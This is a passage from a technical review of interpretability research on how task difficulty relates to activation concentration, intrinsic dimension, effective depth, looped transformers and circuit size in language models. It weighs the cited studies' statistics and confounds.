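Here h is the activation, and T contains the k% of its coordinates with the largest absolute values. For the activation (3, 1, 1, 1) and k = 25, T contains only the 3, which contributes 9 of the 12 units of squared length, so the Top-25% Energy is 0.75. For (2, 2, 2, 2), it is 4/16, or 0.25, the lowest possible value. Multiplying either activation by ten doesn't change its Top-25% Energy.

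A second measure, effective rank, uses all the coordinates. It treats each coordinate's share of the squared length as a probability pᵢ and computes

effective rank = e^H / d, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and d is the number of coordinates. The result is 1 for (2, 2, 2, 2), about 0.58 for (3, 1, 1, 1) and 0.25 for an activation with a single nonzero coordinate, so lower values mean more concentration. (Elsewhere "effective rank" usually describes a set of vectors. Here it describes one.)

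For pure noise, where the coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve, the top 5% would hold about 28% of the squared length and the top 10% about 44%, and the effective rank would be about 0.48.

### Harder tasks, more concentrated activations

Jin and colleagues take the activation from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Most of their prompts ask for the answer straight away, because the pattern was less stable when the model reasoned step by step.

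On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the last activation of Qwen2.5-7B became steadily more concentrated from difficulty level 1 to level 5. The correlation between level and concentration exceeded 0.89 in absolute value on all three plotted measures, but it appears to be across the averages for the five levels. With five points, any correlation below 0.88 would fail the usual test of statistical significance, so a value above 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks.

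A sample of 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which grades difficulty from roughly 1 to 10, better shows the effect on single problems. The correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a sample this large, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce the p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹ that the paper emphasizes for the 7B model. The effect is almost certainly real, but difficulty accounts for only about 2% to 7% of the variation in Top-10% Energy between problems in the two smaller models. Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy for individual inputs and clear only across a dataset.

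They then made multiple-choice questions harder by adding wrong but plausible options, without changing the questions themselves. The benchmark had 10 options per question, and they increased this to 15 and then 20, for example by flipping the sign of an existing option. The last activation of Qwen2.5-3B became more concentrated at each step in almost all of the 14 subjects. They present this as isolating difficulty, but extra options also make the prompt longer and give the model more letters to choose from.

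In another test, the researchers kept the question fixed and expanded the background text from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000. Activations became more concentrated in the final layers as the text grew, but changed little in the middle layers. Finding an answer in a longer text is harder, so this test can't separate the effect of search difficulty from the effect of the number of tokens.

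Internal states also became more concentrated when the context contradicted what the model had learned. Top-5% Energy rose by about 0.06 and effective rank fell by about 0.03. Both measures moved in the same direction in models with around 70 billion parameters.

A smaller experiment suggests that unfamiliarity may matter more than difficulty. The researchers put different kinds of context before simple questions, such as one about the color of a mango's flesh, and recorded the average Top-5% Energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 0.57 after a related true sentence, 0.58 after an irrelevant one, 0.60 after a false one and 0.76 after a single random word such as "Promotion". A stray word hardly makes the question harder, but it does make the prompt odd. It also makes the prompt shorter than a full sentence would, so length can't explain this result. (The effective ranks in the same table, 0.60 to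 0.68, can't come from the formula above. When 5% of the coordinates hold 57% of the squared length, the formula gives at most 0.35. The paper presumably used a different normalization there.)

The correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy depends heavily on the layer. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B it was −0.09, so harder problems had slightly less concentrated activations. Jin and colleagues conclude that concentration in the middle layers isn't a reliable guide to difficulty. The model converts the final layer's activation directly into probabilities for the next token, so some of the effect there could come from what the model is about to write first rather than from how it handles the problem.

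They also used the signal to choose worked examples whose concentration matched that of the question. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% using a standard way of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

### Where the pattern might come from

To find out how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on their artificial web of facts, in which some facts follow from others by rules. They tested the models on facts from the training data, unseen facts that follow by rules of three or more steps, and unseen facts that follow by rules of one or two steps. The last group was the hardest because the short rules often allowed several correct answers. "Harder" in this experiment therefore means more ambiguous, with *fewer* reasoning steps.

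Only the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed a consistent pattern. After 2,500 training steps, its accuracy on the three tests was 81%, 63% and 38%, and its Top-5% Energy was 29.6%, 29.8% and 30.1%. Top-5% Energy rose as accuracy fell, as predicted, but only by half a percentage point, and all three values are close to the 28% expected from noise.

Concentration changed much more during training. On a fixed set of training examples, Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from about 10% to over 60%. Top-5% Energy then fell back to about 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first picks out a few useful features and then, with more training, spreads the information over many coordinates. In their view, the model hasn't had enough training on unfamiliar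 inputs to complete the second phase, so its internal states for those inputs stay concentrated.

If this explanation is right, practice spreads out the activations of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them should widen during the second phase. In the paper's data, the gap instead narrowed slightly between steps 1,500 and 2,500, as Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 points on the easiest test and 0.73 on the hardest. The comparison stops halfway through the 5,000-step run, so the gap might have widened later.

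The paper's mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It relies on weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights, to explain the first phase, but the toy models were trained without weight decay. The theorem also concerns the average absolute size of the coordinates, which falls whenever the whole activation shrinks, even if the coordinates' relative sizes stay the same. And it describes an average over the training set, so it doesn't directly explain why hard inputs should differ from easy ones.

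### The dimension of a text

Viswanathan and colleagues instead treat a text's activations at each layer as a cloud of points and estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension. A text of 1,024 tokens gives a cloud of 1,024 points at each layer.

The estimate uses only distances between points. In an evenly filled region of dimension d, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. To take in twice as many neighbors, one therefore has to go 2^(1/d) times as far. This factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. Neighbors at nearly equal distances are thus a sign of high dimension. The simplest version compares each point's nearest neighbor, at distance r₁, with its second nearest, at distance r₂:

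d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

where the sum runs over all N points. If the logarithms average 0.1, meaning that the second neighbor is typically about 10% farther away, the estimate is 10. Viswanathan and colleagues mostly use a more general version that compares the second and fourth neighbors, which is less sensitive to noise at very short distances. Two other estimators gave similar results. All of them need the points to be roughly evenly distributed within small neighborhoods, and the estimates become unreliable for texts much shorter than 500 tokens.

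The researchers applied this to 2,244 texts and four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. They cut every text to the same length, so length can't explain the results. Although each activation has 4,096 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension was only around 10. It peaked in the early to middle layers. In all four models, texts with higher average surprisal had a higher intrinsic dimension, and this correlation was already present in the early layers.

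Their explanation begins at the last layer, where a linear map turns each activation into logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the logits can vary in more independent ways, the predictions can spread over more tokens, which raises their entropy. In an idealized case where the model's predictions are drawn at random from all possible distributions over D tokens, the average entropy is

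1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D − 1

or roughly ln D − 0.42. That gives 1.9 for ten tokens and 4.2 for a hundred. Real logits aren't distributed so conveniently, and the paper offers no general proof. In Llama, the correlation between the logarithm of the logits' intrinsic dimension and the average entropy was 0.6, so the connection is substantial but far from exact.

The researchers also deliberately made texts less predictable. They cut each text into equal blocks and shuffled them, using blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 tokens. The peak in intrinsic dimension rose as the blocks got smaller. Replacing words with random ones had the same effect in Llama, even when the remaining words stayed in order. The increase was visible with 10% of the words replaced and leveled off at around half. This signal is strong enough that Viswanathan and colleagues also used it to build a classifier of malicious prompts.

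These results concern difficulty in the sense of surprisal, averaged over a whole text. Most tokens in a solution to a hard mathematics problem are easy to predict, so its average surprisal could be low. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* comes closer to the question of task difficulty. It uses 43 problems from level 1 of MATH-500 and 43 from level 5, with three written solutions per problem from each of three Qwen2.5 models. For each solution, it counts how many perpendicular directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance of the token activations, at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model:

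| Model | Directions, level 1 | Directions, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133 | 186 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 127 | 206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 155 | 285 |

This count is much higher than the intrinsic dimension because it doesn't account for curvature. A curve can bend into hundreds of perpendicular directions and still be locally one-dimensional.

The difference between levels is large, and in the 7B model the count separated easy problems from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.96. But the count may partly reflect solution length, because harder problems usually have longer solutions and the states of n tokens can't vary in more than n − 1 directions. A 150-token solution could never reach a count of 155 or 285. The paper reports nearly the same AUROC from the first 20% of each solution, but 20% of a longer solution also contains more tokens. Comparing the first 100 tokens of every solution would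 be a fairer test.

### Complex sentences

A cloud can also consist of one activation from each of many texts. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, used such clouds to compare sentences that differ in grammatical complexity but have almost the same wording. They ran sets of sentences through six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, took the activation at each sentence's last token and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer. All six models predicted the more complex sentences less well, so these sentences were harder for the models as well as for people.

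The researchers joined the same clauses with either "and" or "that". The "that" versions, in which each clause is nested inside the one before, had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension from about the middle layers onward. The researchers also compared "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". People find the second sentence harder because a clause separates the subject from its verb. The harder sentence had a higher dimension in the earlier layers, but the difference disappeared in later layers and reversed in four of the six models. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured at the end of the sentence, where the easier version is still inside its nested clause. Ambiguous sentences also tended to have a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones.

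Controlled pairs like these rule out many of the confounds in the mathematics experiments. They also show that the results depend heavily on the choice of token and layer, since the ranking of the same two sets of sentences can reverse ten layers later.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found a loosely related pattern when comparing models instead of inputs. Llama models that performed better tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer, although the paper calls this only a weak proxy for a model's ability.

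### Shuffling can also lower the dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling had the opposite effect. They took 20-token passages from three collections of text, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and estimated the dimension of the resulting sets of activations in five models. The dimension peaked clearly in the middle layers for ordinary text but stayed low in all layers for shuffled text.

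The conflict doesn't come from the choice of texts. When Viswanathan and colleagues took 20-token passages from their own 2,244 texts, shuffling lowered the peak dimension across last tokens, as Cheng and colleagues had found, even though it raised the peak within a text. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the rise within a text by saying that tokens in a coherent text share a subject, which keeps the dimension low until shuffling breaks the connection. That makes sense, but for last tokens they argue the opposite, that shuffling lowers the dimension because the tokens share less meaning.

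Cheng and colleagues' interpretation of their peak explains this better. They found that the peak is absent in untrained models, grows during training and coincides with the layers where a model first represents grammar and meaning well. The last activation of a coherent passage can reflect what the whole passage was about, and passages can differ in many ways. A scrambled passage has no overall meaning to represent, so its last activation has fewer ways to differ from those of other scrambled passages.

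Baroni and colleagues studied the same kind of cloud and found that complex sentences *raised* its dimension. Scrambled text is therefore a poor substitute for text that is hard but meaningful. This is another reason to be cautious about Suresh and colleagues' experiment, in which an SAE used twice as many features on scrambled text.

### Growth along a context

The dimension also depends on how far into a text the model has read. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, compared activations at the same position in many different texts, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled each activation to length 1 and computed

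d = 1 / E[(x · x′)²]

where x and x′ come from two different texts and E is the average over pairs. The product x · x′ is the cosine of the angle between them. If the activations were divided equally among k perpendicular directions, two of them would coincide with probability 1/k and otherwise have a cosine of zero. The average squared cosine would then be 1/k, and d would be k.

This dimension rose steadily with position. When the researchers randomly reordered the activations within each text, it stayed almost flat, so the growth depends on position. They also found that the 500 activations before a token's could account for up to 80% of the variance in that token's activation. Later activations may therefore carry more information, but much of it comes from earlier in the text.

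The measure is sensitive to anything that all texts have in common. If half of every activation's squared length lies along one shared direction, d can't exceed 4, however varied the rest is. If that share falls to 10%, the limit rises to 100. So some of the growth in d could come from a shared component that shrinks as the texts diverge from their similar openings.

Harder inputs are often longer, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of difficulty from that of position. Here, later positions are associated with a higher dimension, while in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, longer contexts were associated with more concentrated final activations. Comparing easy and hard inputs without matching their lengths could therefore produce either result, even if difficulty had no effect.

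### How both results can be true

The studies differ in what they measure and where:

| Study | Measured on | "Harder" means | Result for harder inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One activation, final layer | Higher level, more options, conflict, longer context | More concentrated |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All tokens of one text, every layer | Higher surprisal, shuffling | Higher dimension |
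| *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* | All tokens of one solution, late layer | Higher level | Higher dimension |
| Baroni and colleagues | Last tokens of many sentences, every layer | More complex grammar | Mostly higher dimension |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of many texts, every layer | Shuffling | Lower dimension in middle layers |

The most important distinction is between how concentrated each activation is and how much a set of activations varies. The activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are each as concentrated as possible, yet they all point in different directions. Conversely, (1, 1, 1, 1) and three multiples of it all lie on a single line, even though each is spread as evenly as possible. Concentration within activations therefore doesn't limit the variety between them, and harder inputs could increase both.

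Differences in layer explain only part of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues found a clear effect only near the end of the model, while most of the dimension results are strongest earlier, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension tracks surprisal in the last layer too. Different meanings of "harder" also can't fully explain the disagreement, because *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* used the same MATH-500 difficulty levels and the same family of models as Jin and colleagues. However, it measured the written solution, while Jin and colleagues measured the end of the question. Nobody appears to have computed both quantities on the same tokens at the same layer, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

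### Why neither measure counts features

An activation can become more concentrated in a few coordinates as more features become active, because features and coordinates are different things. Suppose that every feature direction has length 1 and a component of 0.2 along the first coordinate, and that the remaining parts are at right angles to one another and spread thinly over thousands of other coordinates. Any two features then have a cosine of 0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular. With one feature active at strength 1, the first coordinate holds 4% of the squared length. With 100 active at that strength, the small components add up to 20 along the first coordinate, which gives a squared length of 400. The remaining parts contribute 96, so the first coordinate now holds 81% of the total.

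Someone who looked only at Top-k Energy would conclude that the model had narrowed its focus, even though the number of active features had risen from 1 to 100. Something similar happened in the real SAEs that Delisle and Tan studied, where dozens of features together formed a single dominant direction. The example shows that greater concentration is no evidence that hard inputs have fewer features, though it doesn't show that they have more.

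Intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating a cloud of activations leaves all its distances unchanged. But it measures how activations differ from one another, not how many features each one contains. Lubana and colleagues treat it as an approximation of the number of concepts needed to explain the data, and conclude from its growth that this number changes along a context. The same conclusion doesn't follow for the number of concepts in a single activation. If each text in a large collection activated one feature picked at random from the same 1,000, and all the features were at right angles, the formula in *Priors in Time* would give a dimension of about 1,000, although every activation would have an L0 of 1. An SAE would need 1,000 features in its dictionary to describe these texts, but would need only one of them per token.

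## Do harder tasks use more layers and larger circuits?

A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, applies every layer to every token. In an 80-layer model, a comma goes through the same 80 layers as the decisive step of a proof. (Looking back at earlier tokens takes more compute as a text gets longer, but not as it gets harder.) The model can't run extra layers on a hard token, but it can make more use of the ones it has. On an easy token, its answer might be settled by layer 30, leaving the other 50 layers with little to change. A model's effective depth is the number of layers it relies on to reach an answer.

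Effective depth is distinct from both feature counts and how concentrated the final activation is. It matters for interpretability because SAEs and probes usually read a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, for example, reads layer 31 of 80. If hard inputs take more layers than easy ones, the layer a tool reads may come after the model has reached its conclusion on easy inputs but before it has done so on hard ones.

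### How to tell which layers matter

All the usual methods exploit the fact that each layer adds something to the activation it receives:

h_(l+1) = h_l + c_l

Here h_l is the activation that enters layer l, and c_l is that layer's contribution.

The logit lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It converts that layer's activation into token probabilities the same way the model converts its last one. If "grandson" is already the most likely token at layer 20 of 28 and is also the final answer, the last eight layers only refined the prediction. The lens can miss an answer that a middle layer encodes in a form the final conversion can't decode, so an answer that first appears in a late layer may have been present earlier.

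Another method is to skip a layer. The researcher runs a prompt normally, then runs it again with layer s left out, and compares what each later layer l contributes in the two runs:

change in layer l = ‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

where c̄_l is the contribution with layer s missing. A value near zero means that layer l doesn't build on layer s.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one word and have different answers. The researcher runs the modified prompt, replaces one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the original prompt, and checks how far the original answer comes back:

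recovery = (D_patched − D_modified) / (D_original − D_modified)

D is the raw score of the original prompt's answer minus the raw score of the modified prompt's answer. If D is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the modified prompt and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of 0.5. Patching the changed word at each layer, and then the final token at each layer, shows at which layers information leaves the changed word and arrives at the final token.

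### Two studies that found a fixed depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran most of the experiments in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* on Llama 3.1 70B. They found a sharp change around the middle of the model. Layers in the first half make large contributions relative to the activation, and later layers build on them. In the second half, the contributions shrink. Skipping one of these later layers still alters the prediction for the current token but hardly affects the tokens that follow. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

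To find out whether difficulty changes this pattern, they computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l measures how much skipping layer l changes the computation at later tokens. In a four-layer model, e_l values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first to last give a score of 2, and the reverse order gives 3. If the model used late layers more on hard problems, those problems would have higher scores.

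Csordás and colleagues compared depth scores across the difficulty levels of MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from, and across questions from MQuAKE, where the number of look-ups is known. They used 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with the difficulty level or with the number of look-ups.

They also looked at individual problems. A model that worked through a calculation layer by layer would need the numbers for later steps at later layers. To test this on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's activation with an uninformative average at each layer in turn, to see how late in the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic question, every number mattered until about the middle layer, whether it was needed for an early step or a later one.

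Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models of four sizes, all based on Qwen2.5. They used three datasets that they rank from easy to hard: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday description), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and AIME24 (competition mathematics). They defined effective depth in three ways:

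- the layer where contributions switch from mostly erasing what is in the activation to mostly reinforcing it;
- the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's five likeliest tokens and the model's final five first exceeds 0.3.

These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
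|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | Erasing to reinforcing | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| | Divergence | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| | Top-five overlap | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Erasing to reinforcing | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | Divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Erasing to reinforcing | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
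| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more of their layers for harder problems, though their full results contain weak evidence of a small effect. By the divergence measure, none of the 12 models had a lower effective depth on AIME24 than on GSM8K, and seven used one or two more layers. But by the same measure, all three 32-billion-parameter models had their greatest depth on HellaSwag, the easiest set, so depth does not consistently increase with difficulty.

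The measures are also rough. The effective depth of the same model on the same data is layer 43 or layer 61, depending on the definition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures based on the logit lens are somewhat unstable. In one small model, the divergence measure gave an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, but 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME24. Measures this noisy could rule out a large increase in depth, but not a shift of a layer or two.

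### Family stories

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, controlled difficulty more tightly. They generated short stories about family relations. In one, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth. The last sentence stops just before saying how Elizabeth is related to Michael, and the model has to supply the word "daughter". Each story links between 2 and 10 such relations, with 100 test stories for each length. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to work it out before it writes anything.

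The tests covered pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller ones, accuracy under the logit lens began to rise at the same layer for every story length, and it never rose very far. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. Accuracy that stays close to zero can appear to start rising late, so the models' poor results on long stories might explain some of this gap. However, the total probability of all family words also rose later for long stories, and this measure doesn't depend on getting the answer right.

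In the patching experiments, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story. In longer stories, information about the changed word moved to other tokens at earlier layers. They take this to mean that models use more layers to combine information when the chain of relations is longer. Overall, they describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited.

The effect was clearer after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. LoRA here adjusted only the attention parts (those that bring in information from other tokens) and left the model's general language ability intact. With both methods, patching showed that for longer chains, models started combining information in earlier layers and finished in later ones. With the logit lens,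 only the fully fine-tuned models also reached their answers in later layers for harder stories.

The fully fine-tuned models, however, lost their general language ability completely, and they did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, which were longer than any in their training. The LoRA models handled the longer stories without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to spread the training stories over all its layers has none left for longer ones. The clearest evidence of adaptive depth therefore comes from models that can only complete family stories, so it is a weak guide to the general-purpose models that people want to monitor.

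### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues' setup wasn't controlled enough to detect the differences. Hu and colleagues defined difficulty loosely, averaged their measurements over many tokens, and used some measures that are harder to interpret than the logit lens or patching. Csordás and colleagues also averaged over the tokens of an answer, which can hide a change at a few of them. If one token in twenty relied on ten extra layers, the average would rise by only half a layer, which Hu's measures couldn't have detected. Curth and colleagues measured only the token where the model has to produce the answer.

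The choice of measure also matters. The depth score measures a layer's effect on *later* tokens, so it wouldn't change if a hard question increased late layers' effect on the current token alone. The logit lens could detect that increase because it is applied to the current token.

Difficulty also means different things in these studies. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 differ in subject, style and length as well as difficulty, while the family stories differ mainly in the number of relations. This can't fully explain the differing results, because difficulty in MQuAKE is also measured by the number of steps, and Csordás and colleagues found no effect there. However, they had only 20 questions for each number of steps, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

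The family stories have their own weakness, because stories with more steps are also longer. Information from an early sentence has more tokens to pass through on its way to the answer, and this alone might make it move on sooner. The main patching experiments also used stories almost entirely about brothers and sisters. Since a brother's brother is normally still a brother, an extra sibling adds length but very little difficulty. In longer sibling stories, information left the changed word earlier and reached the final token earlier. When the researchers repeated the test with more varied relations, only the first effect remained.

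My reading of these results, in short, would be too strong if it said that depth never adapts.

Csordás and colleagues did find adaptation when they trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the four examples they examined, deeper steps of a calculation used more layers. The architecture therefore allows adaptive depth, and the fixed pattern probably comes from training on general text. In pretrained models, the results so far are compatible with a small shift at the tokens where an answer forms but count against a large shift across whole solutions.

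### Models that can spend more on some tokens

Some architectures do vary the amount of computation. With early exit, the model stops at a middle layer once its prediction looks certain enough. In a Mixture-of-Depths model, a layer can process only some of the tokens in a text, so a small router selects which ones, and the rest skip the layer. As with BatchTopK, the total budget is fixed but can be distributed unevenly across tokens.

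Other designs vary the width of a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The number of experts per token is usually fixed, like the number of features in a TopK autoencoder, but a router can choose more experts for some tokens than for others.

Looped models, which run the same layers several times, provide the most direct recent evidence on which tokens benefit from more computation. The usual rationale for varying the number of loops, given in *LT2* (2026), is that a model should keep processing tokens whose activations are still changing and stop on those that have settled. *LT2*'s own models, however, use a fixed number of loops in pretraining. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to each block of a model separately, with a router that predicts when to stop. The Ouro models,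 introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), can run their layers up to four times and were designed to use fewer loops on easy inputs than on hard ones.

Most tokens need only one loop. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) reports that its model predicted more than 73% of tokens correctly after the first loop. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added an Ouro-style loop to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and ran every token through it twice. The second loop improved the prediction for only 26% of tokens and made it worse for 22%. For the other 52%, it changed the surprisal by no more than 0.001.

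They then built a model, TaH2, in which a small network decides after each loop whether a token should have another. During training, this network learns from the measured change in surprisal, so it learns to continue when another loop would improve the prediction. The table compares the average accuracy of three versions on ten benchmarks:

| Version | Compute per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
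| One pass for every token | 1.00 | 37.7% |
| Two loops for every token | 1.99 | 39.4% |
| Up to two loops, chosen by token | 1.21 | 40.6% |

The compute figures imply that roughly a fifth of tokens went through a second loop. Giving only selected tokens a second loop worked better than giving every token two loops, and used little more than half the compute. The AdaptiveK paper lacked this kind of control, which compares a variable budget with a fixed one in otherwise similar models.

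In the sample answers that You and colleagues show, the model used more loops for reasoning in ordinary prose than for formulas or finished code. It used more loops throughout its answer to a science question. This fits the pattern Wang and colleagues found for uncertain and near-certain tokens.

But more computation doesn't help with every token that is hard to predict. The surname of a character who has just entered a story may have very high surprisal, but more loops won't reveal it. When You and colleagues trained the deciding network to continue whenever the current prediction was wrong, accuracy on competition problems was 1.1 points lower than when they trained it on the measured improvement. So a model that distributes computation well gives more to the tokens where it helps, rather than to every hard token.

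Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, come closer to a proper difficulty scale by training small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to 10 operations and a maximum of six loops. Some models learned when to stop, and these stopped later on expressions with more operations. Others had no stopping rule during training but were trained to make reasonable predictions after every loop, with more weight on the early ones. After training, the researchers stopped each expression once the model was confident. These models needed about 1.5 loops on average to reach 99% accuracy, compared with an average of 3.5 across training runs when every expression got the same number of loops. They stayed uncertain for longer on expressions with more operations, although nothing in the training indicated which ones were hard.

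As with the family stories, harder expressions were also longer, and the models had learned only this one task. For general language models, the same paper gives the average number of loops Ouro used on six benchmarks. The smaller Ouro model used 2.72 loops on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 2.65 on the harder ARC-Challenge. These numbers aren't comparable, because Popescu and colleagues set the stopping threshold separately for each benchmark and gave the model more worked examples on ARC-Challenge, so the lower number there isn't good evidence against adaptation.

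### Longer answers add computation

An ordinary model can also do more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers. That pass takes the earlier tokens as input at the first layer, so every layer can use a result that emerged only at the last layer of the previous pass. A 500-token solution from an 80-layer model involves 40,000 layer applications, compared with 80 for a one-token answer.

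Csordás and colleagues describe written reasoning as a way around the lack of step-by-step work inside the layers. Results from Hu and colleagues support this. Four of the 12 models they studied had learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and these four used no more depth per token than the models they were based on. The four models' advantage on hard problems seems to come from writing more tokens.

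A solution to a hard problem could involve many more concepts than a solution to an easy one simply because it has more tokens, even if each token involved the same number of concepts. A TopK autoencoder would handle that growth because it uses a fixed number of features per token, so a longer solution gets more features in total. It would fall short only if individual tokens also needed more features.

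### Active features and features that matter

Layers are a coarse unit, so a more direct approach is to count the features or neurons an answer depends on. Many active features don't affect the answer. For example, when a model has to name the recipient in a sentence about two people and a gift, features for the past tense or for commas may be active, but they don't help it choose between the two names.

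Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, counted both kinds of feature in GPT-2 Small on two tasks. In number comparison, the model sees the year something began and has to complete a later year for its end. In name tracking, a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. The SAE used an average of 32 features per token.

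For each active feature, Elimadi estimated an attribution:

attribution = (∂Y/∂f) × (f − f′)

Y is the model's preference for the right answer over wrong ones, f is the feature's coefficient, and f′ is its coefficient on an altered prompt, such as one with the names swapped. If the coefficient drops from 3 to 1 and each unit adds 0.2 to Y, the attribution is 0.4. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero. The method therefore finds features that distinguish one answer from another, but it can miss a feature that the task needs on every prompt, such as one that marks the sentence as being about a gift.

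Elimadi also measured circuits, using connections between the model's own components instead of SAE features. The model has 32,491 such connections. The test keeps the most important ones, gives all the others the values they have on altered prompts, and checks how much of the behavior survives:

faithfulness = (Y_circuit − Y_altered) / (Y_normal − Y_altered)

These are the results for the ordinary version of the model. The ranges cover three separately trained SAEs, and the circuit sizes are the smallest tested that reached each level:

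| | Number comparison | Name tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 533–563 | 1,556–1,634 |
| Features carrying 90% of attribution | 78–90 | 341–363 |
| Connections for 85% faithfulness | 128 | 1,000 |
| Connections for 90% faithfulness | 256 | 4,000 |
| Connections for 95% faithfulness | 8,000 | 16,000 |

About 15% of the active features in number comparison and 22% in name tracking carried nearly all the attribution. L0 is therefore much larger than the number of features that determine an answer. But an active feature can be useful to a monitor even if the answer doesn't depend on it, for example if it marks a request as harmful.

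Name tracking involved about four times as many important features as number comparison. Its circuit had 16 times as many connections when the required faithfulness was 90%, but only twice as many at 95%, so a comparison of circuit sizes means little without the faithfulness threshold.

The number of active features is also a poor guide to the size of a circuit. Elimadi compared the ordinary model with one trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. On name tracking, the resistant model had 26% fewer active features. Its circuit was the same size as the ordinary model's at 85% faithfulness, but a quarter of the size at 90% and an eighth at 95%.

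### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B instead of SAE features. This avoids reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that an SAE fails to capture. They found that neuron circuits can be about as small as circuits of SAE features if one measures the neurons before the model mixes their outputs together and uses a better attribution method. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that neuron circuits would be far too large to be useful.

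About 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". The model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged when every other neuron was held at its average value, but it almost disappeared when only these neurons were.

They also traced the circuit for a two-step question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, which is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

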